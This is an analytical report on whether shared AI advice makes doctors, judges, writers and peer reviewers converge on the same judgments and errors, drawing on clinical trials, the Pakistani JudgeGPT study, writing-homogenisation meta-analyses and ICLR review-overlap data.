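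Their second readings suggest that they kept most of it. The average radiologist changed the verdict on 50 of the 336 images. About 37 of these changes matched the AI's verdict, and 83% of those were correct. The results were worse for individual fractures. Each radiologist withdrew about 35 marks where the AI had none, and about 16 of these had been on real fractures. The average number of missed fractures rose from 41 to 47 out of 206, although radiologists identified more of the examinations that contained a fracture. Radiologists would have made some changes on any second reading. Pauling and colleagues do not report whether different radiologists withdrew marks from the same real fractures.

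### A trial that recorded hidden advice

Cusacovich and colleagues ran a trial with Spanish family doctors and recorded the AI system's suggestions even when doctors could not see them, so their data can be used to estimate how wrong advice affects a second opinion. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases, with the suggestions randomly shown or hidden in each. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family doctors judged without knowing whether the suggestions had been visible.

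The system's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. Doctors who could not see the suggestion may have made the same error because the patient's symptoms pointed to the wrong disease.

If two doctors see the same patient and err independently, the chance that both give the system's wrong diagnosis is (19/47)², or about 16%, when neither sees the suggestion, and (29/51)², or about 32%, when both do. Seeing the suggestion thus raises one doctor's chance of giving that diagnosis by about 16 percentage points, and roughly doubles the chance that both doctors give it.

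This calculation assumes that every such case is equally misleading. In practice, some cases would mislead most doctors and others very few. If the chance of matching the wrong suggestion is 20 percentage points above average in half the cases and 20 points below in the rest, both results rise by four points, to about 20% and 36%. Advice therefore increases shared errors by the same amount as before.

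The calculation also assumes that both doctors would see the same suggestion. In the trial, the system based its suggestions on the live conversation, so two doctors who asked different questions might have received different advice. That would lower the 32%. A second doctor who enters the first doctor's notes into the same system is more likely to see the same suggestion.

The margin of error around the adjusted 17-point difference runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8 (P = 0.09). If we take the adjusted unaided rate of 38.8% as fixed, the chance that both doctors match the wrong suggestion is 15% without advice and could be anywhere from 13% to 57% with it. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a slight reduction in shared mistakes to a nearly fourfold increase.

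The system's suggestion was right in the other 162 consultations, if every consultation had a leading suggestion. In these, doctors' first diagnosis matched the suggestion in 47 of 73 cases when it was hidden (64%) and 73 of 89 when it was visible (82%). This rise of about 18 points is close to the 17-point rise for wrong suggestions. On these figures, seeing a suggestion influenced doctors about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, as the first view of shared advice predicts.

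Because the system was right more often than wrong, the gains in agreement were still larger than the losses. The table applies the same calculation to 100 patients who each see two doctors. The system is right about 62 of the patients and wrong about the other 38.

| | Neither doctor sees the advice | Both doctors see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both match a right suggestion | 26 | 42 |
| Both match a wrong suggestion | 6 | 12 |
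| Share of these matching pairs that are wrong | 19% | 23% |

With advice, about 16 more patients would get the right diagnosis from both doctors. The number who get the same wrong diagnosis from both would double, rising by six. Patients whose doctors agree could trust that agreement almost as much as without advice, but those given the same wrong diagnosis twice would have little reason to seek a third opinion.

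The trial's totals also suggest that wrong advice led doctors to miss some diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. Doctors' first diagnosis was right in 61 of the 120 consultations without visible advice and 79 of the 140 with it. Subtracting the cases in which they matched a right suggestion leaves 14 correct diagnoses among the 47 cases where the hidden suggestion was wrong, and 6 among the 51 where the visible suggestion was wrong. This assumes that the judges counted every correct first diagnosis as a match when the system was also right. If so, doctors who saw wrong advice were less than half as likely to find the correct diagnosis, and a second doctor would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

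The result is more favourable for the doctors' full lists of three diagnoses. After adjustment, the lists included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with advice and 62.3% without (P = 0.01). The gain for the first diagnosis alone was about nine percentage points and could be due to chance (P = 0.08). A doctor who puts the system's wrong suggestion first may still list the right disease second and order a test for it. Two doctors who share a wrong first diagnosis could therefore still find the right one if they compare their full lists.

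Advice helped most on the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy for the full list by about 44 points, but it lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how often unaided doctors had failed on the same cases. This exaggerates the contrast, because some cases would count as hard only because those doctors were unlucky. Even so, advice plausibly does most harm where doctors would have been right without it. The trial prevented doctors from consulting reference works or colleagues, so advice may have helped them more than it would in an ordinary clinic.

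### How radiologists use the same AI in practice

Hospital records show whether doctors still respond differently to the same advice after years of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study covers about 117,000 scans taken before and after the tool was introduced.

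Radiologists accepted the tool's answer in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped examining them as critically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot yet tell which, because they have no independent judgment of which scans contained clots.

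A loss of skill could also make people defer more to AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, doctors who rely on the same tool would gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice its mistakes.

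Acceptance rates varied widely between radiologists. Five years after the tool arrived, the median radiologist rejected almost none of its flags, while those near the top of the range rejected about half. Women rejected 11.6% on average and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference, unlike in the experiments with novices and experts.

Radiologists also differed in how often they looked at the tool's evidence. Those who looked at its highlighted image for about a quarter of the flags accepted 91% of flags. Those who rarely looked and those who looked most often both accepted about 81%. These similar rates may reflect different habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists ignore the flags and rely on their own reading, while others study the evidence closely and find reasons to reject the flags.

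Some of the variation is probably chance. After the tool was introduced, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the tool flagged about 11% of scans, or roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 30% of those with seven flags would reject none and 9% would reject three or more. Chance also affects the spread of diagnosis rates. The middle half of radiologists found clots in 0% to 12% of scans before the tool and in 7% to 13% afterwards, but the average number of scans per radiologist also doubled, which would have narrowed the range even if their judgments had not become more alike.

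Real differences between radiologists do not automatically protect patients. One senior radiologist signs each report, so a sceptical colleague can't correct a mistake on a scan she never sees. For the individual patient, these differences resemble noise, since the diagnosis may depend on who is on duty.

Rejecting flags also helps only if the radiologist rejects the right ones. Suppose 84 of every 100 flags are real clots, which is the share that radiologists accepted. A radiologist who rejects 50 flags dismisses at least 34 real clots, because only 16 flags are false alarms. One who accepts every flag misses none of those clots but treats 16 patients unnecessarily with drugs that can cause bleeding. If both radiologists read the same scan, each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

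Variation in how radiologists respond to the tool could also protect patients by helping to reveal when it has become unreliable. If a new scanner or a software update caused such a problem, radiologists who still examined the tool's flags critically would start rejecting more of them, and the hospital might notice. A hospital where everyone accepted every flag would not get this warning. The warning is useful only if someone tracks the rejections and finds out whether they were correct.

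Later scans give a little evidence about who was right when a radiologist and the tool disagreed. Among the few patients scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a flag, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, both found none on the later scan in 54% of cases. These results cannot settle who was right the first time, because clots can form or dissolve between scans and doctors choose which patients to scan again. The sceptical radiologists may be catching the tool's false alarms or sending people home with untreated clots. Death rates were roughly the same before and after the tool's introduction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use its gradual rollout to estimate its effects on diagnostic skill and patients' health.

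## Whether similar writing means similar judgment

A later scan can sometimes show whether a radiologist was right, but most writing has no right answer, so researchers compare people's texts with one another. They find that AI assistance makes texts more alike on average. When people serve as a check, how similar their judgments are matters more than how similar their texts are. Two judges can use the same stock phrases and reach opposite decisions, or make the same legal mistake in different words.

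### How a computer compares texts

The usual method turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates on a map. A computer model assigns the numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar coordinates. Researchers then calculate the similarity of two texts from the angle between their vectors, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the vectors' matching coordinates and adding the results, and the bottom adjusts for the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

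Real vectors often have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose three people suggest ways to improve a city's buses, and their texts have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each vector has a length of 1, so the similarity of the first two texts is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and their distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The other two distances are 1 and 0.4, so the average is 0.53. Three other people write with an AI's help, and their texts have the vectors (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average distance is 0.10, so the texts written with AI are more alike.

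Two groups can have the same average distance between their stories but divide among plots differently. Suppose five writers use one plot and five use another, and the distance between two stories is 0 if they share a plot and 1 if they don't. Of the 45 pairs of stories, 25 have different plots, so the average distance is 25/45, or about 0.56. Ten writers with ten different plots would have the same average if every two stories were 0.56 apart. But a flaw in one plot would affect five stories in the first group and only one in the second. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) therefore separates three aspects of diversity: how many kinds of idea there are, how evenly people divide among them, and how far apart the kinds are. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also uses several measures, because each has limits.

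Vectors also tend to reflect a text's subject and style more than its verdict. Two long rulings on the same bail application may have almost identical vectors even if one grants bail and the other refuses it. Texts can converge in wording, ideas or conclusions, and any of these can happen without the others. The table gives examples for two judges ruling on the same application.

| The two rulings | Wording | Ideas | Conclusion |
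|---|---|---|---|
| Both use an AI's standard paragraphs, but one grants bail because the defendant has a job and the other refuses it because of missed court dates | Similar | Different | Different |
| Both discuss the defendant's job in their own words, but only one finds it reassuring enough to grant bail | Different | Similar | Different |
| One grants bail because of the job and the other because the evidence is weak | Different | Different | Same |

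A vector comparison would probably rate the first pair as the most similar, although it is the third pair that agrees.

### The average effect of AI on similarity

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people who created something with AI and people who worked alone. Most of the studies covered text. Many used vectors to measure similarity, while others asked human experts to rate the variety of meanings. Overall, similarity was slightly higher among people who used AI, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results) did not explain the difference.

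A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from people with AI would be higher than one from people without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect depended on the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer divided the studies by task into four types, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The researchers found no strong evidence of differences among the other three types, which were writing, visual art and very open exercises such as listing creative uses for a paperclip.

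Professional judgments resemble the first type most, since a doctor or judge also has to answer a defined question. AI might therefore make professional judgments more alike than the average of 0.334 suggests. But a defined problem also has fewer good solutions, so people's answers may have become more alike partly because more people found a good one. Similarity scores don't show whether people converged on a good solution or on the same mistake.

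De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in studies that compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments because fashions and subjects also change over time. In another small group of studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. If the same happens with professional judgments, keeping AI away from a second reader on one case would not make that reader fully independent, because regular use on other cases could already have made the reader's unaided judgments more like those of colleagues.

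An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect, with AI assistance lowering the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. On the same bell-curve assumption, a diversity score from the AI-assisted group would be lower than one from the unassisted group about 73% of the time.

That estimate rests on six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants. Without one outlier, the estimate falls to 0.66. The results also varied so much that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a reduction of two standard deviations. One of the four studies may not belong in the comparison. Its title describes an evaluation of short stories by people and by language models, and Holzner and colleagues do not include it in their own analysis of how creative people are with AI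 assistance. It may therefore measure how similar models' stories are rather than how much a model's help makes people's stories more similar.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the better guide because it draws on almost five times as many studies. The effect has the same direction in both analyses. Holzner and colleagues also found that AI assistance made individuals' work somewhat more creative, by 0.27 standard deviations, so a person can benefit from AI while the group's work becomes less varied.

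### Similar wording

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that AI models favour particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. People who ask a model to polish their drafts may therefore sound more alike even if they had already decided what to say. This fits experiments cited by Sourati and colleagues, in which polishing by language models hid clues to the writers' politics and personality.

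How much AI assistance makes people's writing alike depends on the tool. In an early experiment, Padmakumar and He studied people who wrote argumentative essays with different language models. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reports that the similarity of these essays depended on how diverse each model's suggestions were. A tool that offers every user the same few continuations will probably make texts more alike than one that offers a wider range.

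Changes in style can still affect how other people judge a text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* studies how AI assistance changes readers' impressions of writers and their views. For example, if several advisers hold different views but an AI gives all their memos the same confident tone, a manager who relies on the memos as a check may think the advisers agree more than they do.

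### Similar ideas

In a well-known early experiment on how AI affects the ideas in a text, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them plot ideas from a language model. Holzner and colleagues list 293 participants and identify the model as GPT-4. Doshi and Hauser used ratings of qualities such as novelty to assess individual stories, and cosine similarity to measure the variety of the whole collection. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* reports that the plot ideas made individual writers more creative but reduced the diversity of their stories as a group.

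Both results can be true because one measures the quality of each story and the other measures how similar the stories are. A writer with a dull idea gains by replacing it with a better one from the AI, and a reader can appreciate the better story without seeing any others. The loss of variety appears only when someone compares the stories and finds that several writers took similar suggestions. Because the AI supplied plot ideas and people then wrote their own stories, the similarity probably went beyond shared phrases.

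The experiment doesn't directly measure mistakes, because there is no single correct plot. But the same pattern could weaken a group that searches for problems. Suppose a building plan has 20 hazards, and five inspectors each find four of them at random. Together they will find about 13 on average. Now suppose an AI points out the same four hazards to all five inspectors, and each finds two of the remaining 16 at random. Each inspector's list grows from four hazards to six, but the group's average total falls from about 13 to about 12.

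In this example, the group finds fewer hazards in total with AI because inspectors who have the AI's list find fewer of their own. If each still found four of the remaining 16, the group would find about 16 in total, three more than without AI. The effect on the group therefore depends on whether people add the AI's ideas to their own or use them instead.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that replacement is common. It studied people who wrote with an opinionated assistant that offered suggestions as they typed. Writers spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and instead evaluated and developed the assistant's suggestions, which the researchers call reactive writing. A person who writes this way can still reject a bad suggestion, but is less likely to bring up a consideration that the assistant left out.

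*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as choosing gifts. The reanalysis also found that quality rose while diversity fell, but the original experiment was designed to study individual creativity, not the diversity of a group.

People can also converge on ideas that fit them badly. *When Stereotypes GTG* describes a study which found that AI suggestions moved writing toward Western cultural norms, so Indian writers described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. These writers presumably knew more about the festivals than the model did, but their texts lost some of that knowledge, much as people with AI advice lost some of their unique human knowledge in the experiments by Fügener and colleagues.

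### Similar conclusions

*When Stereotypes GTG* summarises research on how predictive text affects the opinions people express in reviews. People wrote more positive reviews when a model's suggestions leaned positive, and more negative reviews when the suggestions leaned negative. A review is a judgment, so the tool had changed more than the style. But someone may accept a phrase such as "great service" because it is convenient, without thinking any better of the restaurant.

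In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI writing assistants change people's opinions as well as their writing. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue that it is good, some used one set up to argue that it is bad, and the rest wrote without AI. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own opinions afterward. The assistants changed both what people wrote and what they said in the survey. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

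Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, which *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) describes. Participants wrote about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position.

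Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and did not notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people who write with a biased assistant express its view themselves, and expressing a view can change what they believe.

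As with the Kentucky judges, a shift in the average does not show that people became more alike. Suppose three people's views on a five-point scale are 2, 3 and 4, and the assistant's suggestions correspond to 5. If each person moves up by half a point, their views become 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and they disagree as much as before. If each instead moves a quarter of the way toward 5, their views become 2.75, 3.5 and 4.25. The average rises by half a point in both cases, but people come closer together only in the second. To tell which happened, researchers would need to compare how much opinions varied with and without the assistant.

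Both kinds of shift are a problem for a group that is supposed to correct errors. If a question has a right answer and everyone moves half a point away from it, the group's average error grows by half a point, even though its members disagree as much as before. People who use assistants with different biases may disagree more. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the two assistants generated text supporting opposite conclusions, so they would have pushed their users' opinions apart.

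The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, and ordinary ones may be more balanced. But ordinary assistants may still not be neutral, since Patel and colleagues found a shared lean in the legal judgments of 26 models.

In the *Science Advances* experiments, the suggestions appeared while people were writing their own arguments about the issue. A judge who uses a chatbot to draft a ruling is in a similar position, but knows more about the subject than most participants did and has to give reasons for the decision.

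### Judges who draft with a chatbot

Pakistan's judicial academy worked with researchers to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for the country's trial courts that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan, to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

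When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, selects the ten passages that best match its search terms and uses them to write an answer. Judges who ask similar questions are therefore likely to receive answers based on many of the same passages. JudgeGPT is thus a clear case of shared advice, although the advice is more often about the law in general than about a particular defendant.

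Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges wrote before and after the trial began, and used software to estimate how much of each one AI had written. The estimated AI share averaged 15% in the group without JudgeGPT. It was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT after training, and 28 points higher among those who used it after only the general course. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 191 judges, and a more cautious test could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect (P = 0.16). In the group without JudgeGPT, 55% of survey respondents still said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week.

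Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT with training. Districts where this share was 20 percentage points higher resolved about 6% more cases and had 0.17 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. The difference in appeals is less than 1% of the average, which was 19.4 per 1,000, and it could be due to chance (P = 0.08).

A large rise in the appeal rate would suggest that faster decisions had become worse. But the rate does not measure how often judges are wrong, because someone who loses a case may not appeal if a polished ruling looks hard to challenge. Even the results of appeals could mislead if the judges who hear them use the same chatbot and accept the same misreading of the law. Mehmood and colleagues do not yet have those results, which may take several years.

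They also found little change in bias. A language model scored the opinions from 0 to 3 for bias against women and for bias in favour of Islam. Without JudgeGPT, the averages were 0.26 and 0.42. For judges who used it after training, the first score was an estimated 0.01 higher and the second an estimated 0.03 lower. The margins of error are about ±0.15 and ±0.17, so the trial could have missed a substantial change, especially in the first score. Judges could also have become more alike without the averages changing.

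The trial's measure of quality may be biased toward AI-assisted text, because the GPT model used as the evaluator came from the same family as JudgeGPT and may rate prose like its own more highly. The evaluator compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. It rated the later ones better in 59% of comparisons for judges who used JudgeGPT with training, against 42% for the group without it. Two Pakistani lawyers also compared 90 pairs of opinions. Excluding ties, their choices matched the model's in 71% of comparisons, nearly as often as they matched each other's (73%). The model's ratings therefore reflect something that lawyers also value, but they could still be somewhat biased toward AI-assisted text.

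Mehmood and colleagues report no measure of similarity between judges. Their original plan listed the diversity of arguments among the outcomes, but the published results cover only readability and the number of references to statutes and precedents, neither of which changed significantly. The number of references could stay the same even if every judge began to cite the same few cases. The trial therefore shows that judges probably used AI in their opinions, but not that their opinions, reasons or decisions became more alike.

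### What judges ask for

Records of the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT give some idea of where convergence would be most likely. For the average user, about 40% of conversations included general questions about the law, 17% included requests to improve existing text, 15% requests for new text and 12% requests for legal sources. About 8% included a question about what the judge should decide in a particular case. In a separate classification, judges handed over a substantial part of their work, such as the decision, the reasoning or the whole opinion, in about 18% of conversations.

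These uses carry different risks. A judge who has decided to refuse bail and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar will sound more like other users, but the decision stays the same. A judge who supplies the facts and asks who should win may adopt the chatbot's conclusion. The influence of answers to general legal questions is harder to trace. Suppose two judges ask how long a party has to request a review, and both receive the same wrong answer. Each may then reject a valid request in a ruling that contains no AI text. Both would have made the same mistake from the same source, but software that detects AI writing would find nothing, and comparing the rulings' vectors might show no unusual similarity.

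Asking the same source can also prevent such mistakes. Courts are supposed to apply the same rules, and a tool that helps judges find the right precedent will make their decisions more alike in a way most people would welcome. The noise argument is strongest on questions like these.

Compared with judges who had JudgeGPT but only the general course, trained judges used a larger share of their conversations to improve or summarise text and a smaller share for general legal questions. Their training had warned them that the chatbot was more likely to invent answers to such questions. This difference in use should make trained judges' wording converge more than their understanding of the law. But they also sent far more messages, about 212 on average compared with 25 in the other group, so they may still have asked more legal questions in total.

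American federal judges use AI less intensively, and mainly for research. LawNext reports that Northwestern University researchers surveyed 502 randomly selected judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. About 62% of those who responded used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly. Judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, and use may have grown since the survey.

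Among the judges, 30% said they used AI for legal research, the most common use. Only 1.8% said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, so a study of similarity in the wording of federal rulings would miss the most common use. The same share said they used AI to make decisions, and 4.5% said they used it to inform decisions. Use was also concentrated among a few suppliers. About 38% of judges had used the AI research tools of Westlaw, a legal database, and 29% had used ChatGPT.

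Judges may also receive AI advice without knowing it. About 40% said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some were unsure what their staff did. One judge recalled a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited did not exist. A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but it is harder to notice that an AI has misstated a real one. If the clerks of several judges on an appeals panel rely on the same research tool, the judges could read separately written memos that contain the same error.

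## Whether peer reviewers and second readers still judge separately

In both peer review and the double reading of mammograms, more than one person judges the same item, and each extra person helps by noticing what the others miss. AI could make each of them better at the job while reducing how much they add to one another's work. An appeals panel whose clerks share a research tool faces the same risk.

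### How often reviewers raise the same problem

Reviewers of the same paper have traditionally found different faults with it. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study in which two reviewers usually had no criticism in common. To see whether this still holds, Gusev analysed about 299,000 reviews of 85,000 papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, along with reviews from two similar conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and several groups of journals.

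Gusev compared the individual criticisms in reviews, because similarity scores for whole texts cannot show whether two reviews make the same criticism. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems raised in each review, counting anything the authors could answer with one fix as one problem. Then, given only the lists for a single paper, the model grouped the entries that described the same problem. For example, two reviewers who complain that the authors tested only small models raise the same problem, but two who each ask for a comparison with a different rival method raise two problems.

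The overlap between two reviews is then:

overlap = number of problems in both lists / number of problems in the shorter list

If one review raises eight problems and the other five, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. Gusev averaged this over all pairs of reviews of a paper, and then over papers. The years in the table are conference years, so the 2027 reviews date from autumn 2026.

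| ICLR | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews | 10.5% | 9.1% | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.7 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Only the last two columns are directly comparable, because they cover reviews during the discussion phase, while the earlier columns cover final versions. The overlap nearly doubled between those two conferences, but about 75% of the problems in a third review were still new in 2027, down from about 85% in 2026. Three reviewers together raised 0.9 fewer problems in 2027 than in 2026, which is roughly a sixth of what one more reviewer contributes.

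Overlap also rose in the latest round at the other two conferences, from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML. Among the journals, it rose most at the F1000 group, by 5.8 points between 2019–2023 and 2026.

Reviewers who make the same criticism may all be right. If a paper's main experiment is invalid, an editor is better off when all three reviewers point it out, and on the third view of shared advice, that would be a gain. Gusev did not judge whether the criticisms were correct. The data also can't be used to detect the most damaging shared error in peer review, which is when no reviewer mentions a serious flaw. But that is more likely to happen if the three reviews cover fewer issues.

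### Whether language models explain the rise

Gusev used a detector called MELD to flag reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. At a threshold that flagged only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023, MELD flagged 45% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 63% in 2027.

Some papers have obvious flaws that every reviewer notices, so comparing reviews of different papers could mislead. Gusev therefore compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, two flagged reviews overlapped 3.0 points more than two unflagged ones in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points more in 2026–2027. The gap was 4.7 points at NeurIPS, 4.0 at ICML and 5.4 across the journals.

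Luna might match criticisms more easily when they are worded in the style of a language model, so Gusev had it rewrite pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised their overlap by only 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. MELD might also flag people who would make common criticisms anyway. To test this, Gusev treated the 45% of older ICLR reviews with the highest MELD scores as flagged. The gap was negative for 2020 to 2022 and close to zero for 2023, whose reviews were due before ChatGPT's release.

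These checks make it likely that flagged reviews are more alike in substance as well as style, but they do not prove that using a language model was the cause. Reviewers who use one may be short of time or new to the topic, and might have kept to the more obvious problems even without it.

Flagged reviews also do not account for the whole rise. Between 2026 and 2027, overlap between two unflagged ICLR reviews rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, an increase of 3.7 points, compared with 9.3 points across all pairs. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take criticisms from a language model and put them in their own words, which a text detector would miss.

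Other changes may have contributed. ICLR's 2027 review form asked for "critical weaknesses" rather than just weaknesses, which could have led reviewers to focus on the same main flaws. The number of papers in the sample also doubled, to about 40,600, so the conference presumably needed many reviewers with less experience. Gusev's checks do not isolate the effect of either change, but neither would explain why flagged reviews overlap more than unflagged reviews of the same paper.

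Reviewers' growing focus on the appendix, the supplementary material at the end of a paper, also suggests that many criticisms now have a common source. Research that Gusev cites found that more than half of the weaknesses that language models list in their reviews concern the appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses that concerned the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027, the same year overlap jumped.

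The measurements depend on language models. Human labels confirmed that Luna finds nearly all the criticisms in a review, but no human checked how it matched them. Three other models checked the matches, and when each repeated the whole procedure on a smaller sample, the rise from 2026 to 2027 was between 7.9 and 9.6 points, compared with 7.0 for Luna. The models could still share a mistake. Detectors are also unreliable at identifying who used AI. A second detector, GigaCheck, flagged about 17% of ICLR reviews in both years, although the pairs it flagged also overlapped more.

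The pattern first appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) converted each paper's reviews into vectors and identified the reviews closest to and furthest from the average. The closest reviews, as a group, had a higher estimated share of AI text than the furthest. This measure reflects similarity in both wording and content. In Gusev's data, the similarity of whole reviews had been rising since 2020 but barely changed in 2027, when overlap in criticisms jumped, so similar text is a poor guide to whether reviewers make the same criticisms.

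### Reviews written with help and reviews written by a model

MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that Luna had only polished, so many flagged reviews may contain a person's own judgment. Reviews that a model writes from start to finish resemble one another more strongly.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection company had classified as fully AI-generated. They compared reviews of different papers, which should have little in common. The average similarity was 0.486 among the AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest. The difference is small, but it suggests that AI-generated reviews contain more remarks that would fit almost any paper.

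The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when AI wrote them and 0.811 when they came from the conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so the AI reviewers agreed partly for reasons that human reviewers did not share. An editor who received two such reviews could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

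People who use a model appear to pass on only part of this uniformity. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of several hundred papers with those of human reviewers, some of whom had apparently used AI to write part of their reviews. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10, regardless of quality. Reviewers with AI help also favoured middling ratings and rated weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, but they still distinguished weak papers from strong ones.

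For ICLR papers with little sign of AI text, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.6 points higher than those of unaided reviewers, while aided reviewers' ratings were only 0.24 points higher. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that AI use moved reviewers' ratings about a seventh of the way toward the model's. The shift may be small because many reviewers used AI only to improve their wording and never asked it for a rating, rather than because they considered the model's judgment and resisted it.

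### A trial that changed the rules

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026. One of the conference's two rules for reviewers banned language models altogether. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban. They also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one rule or the other and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

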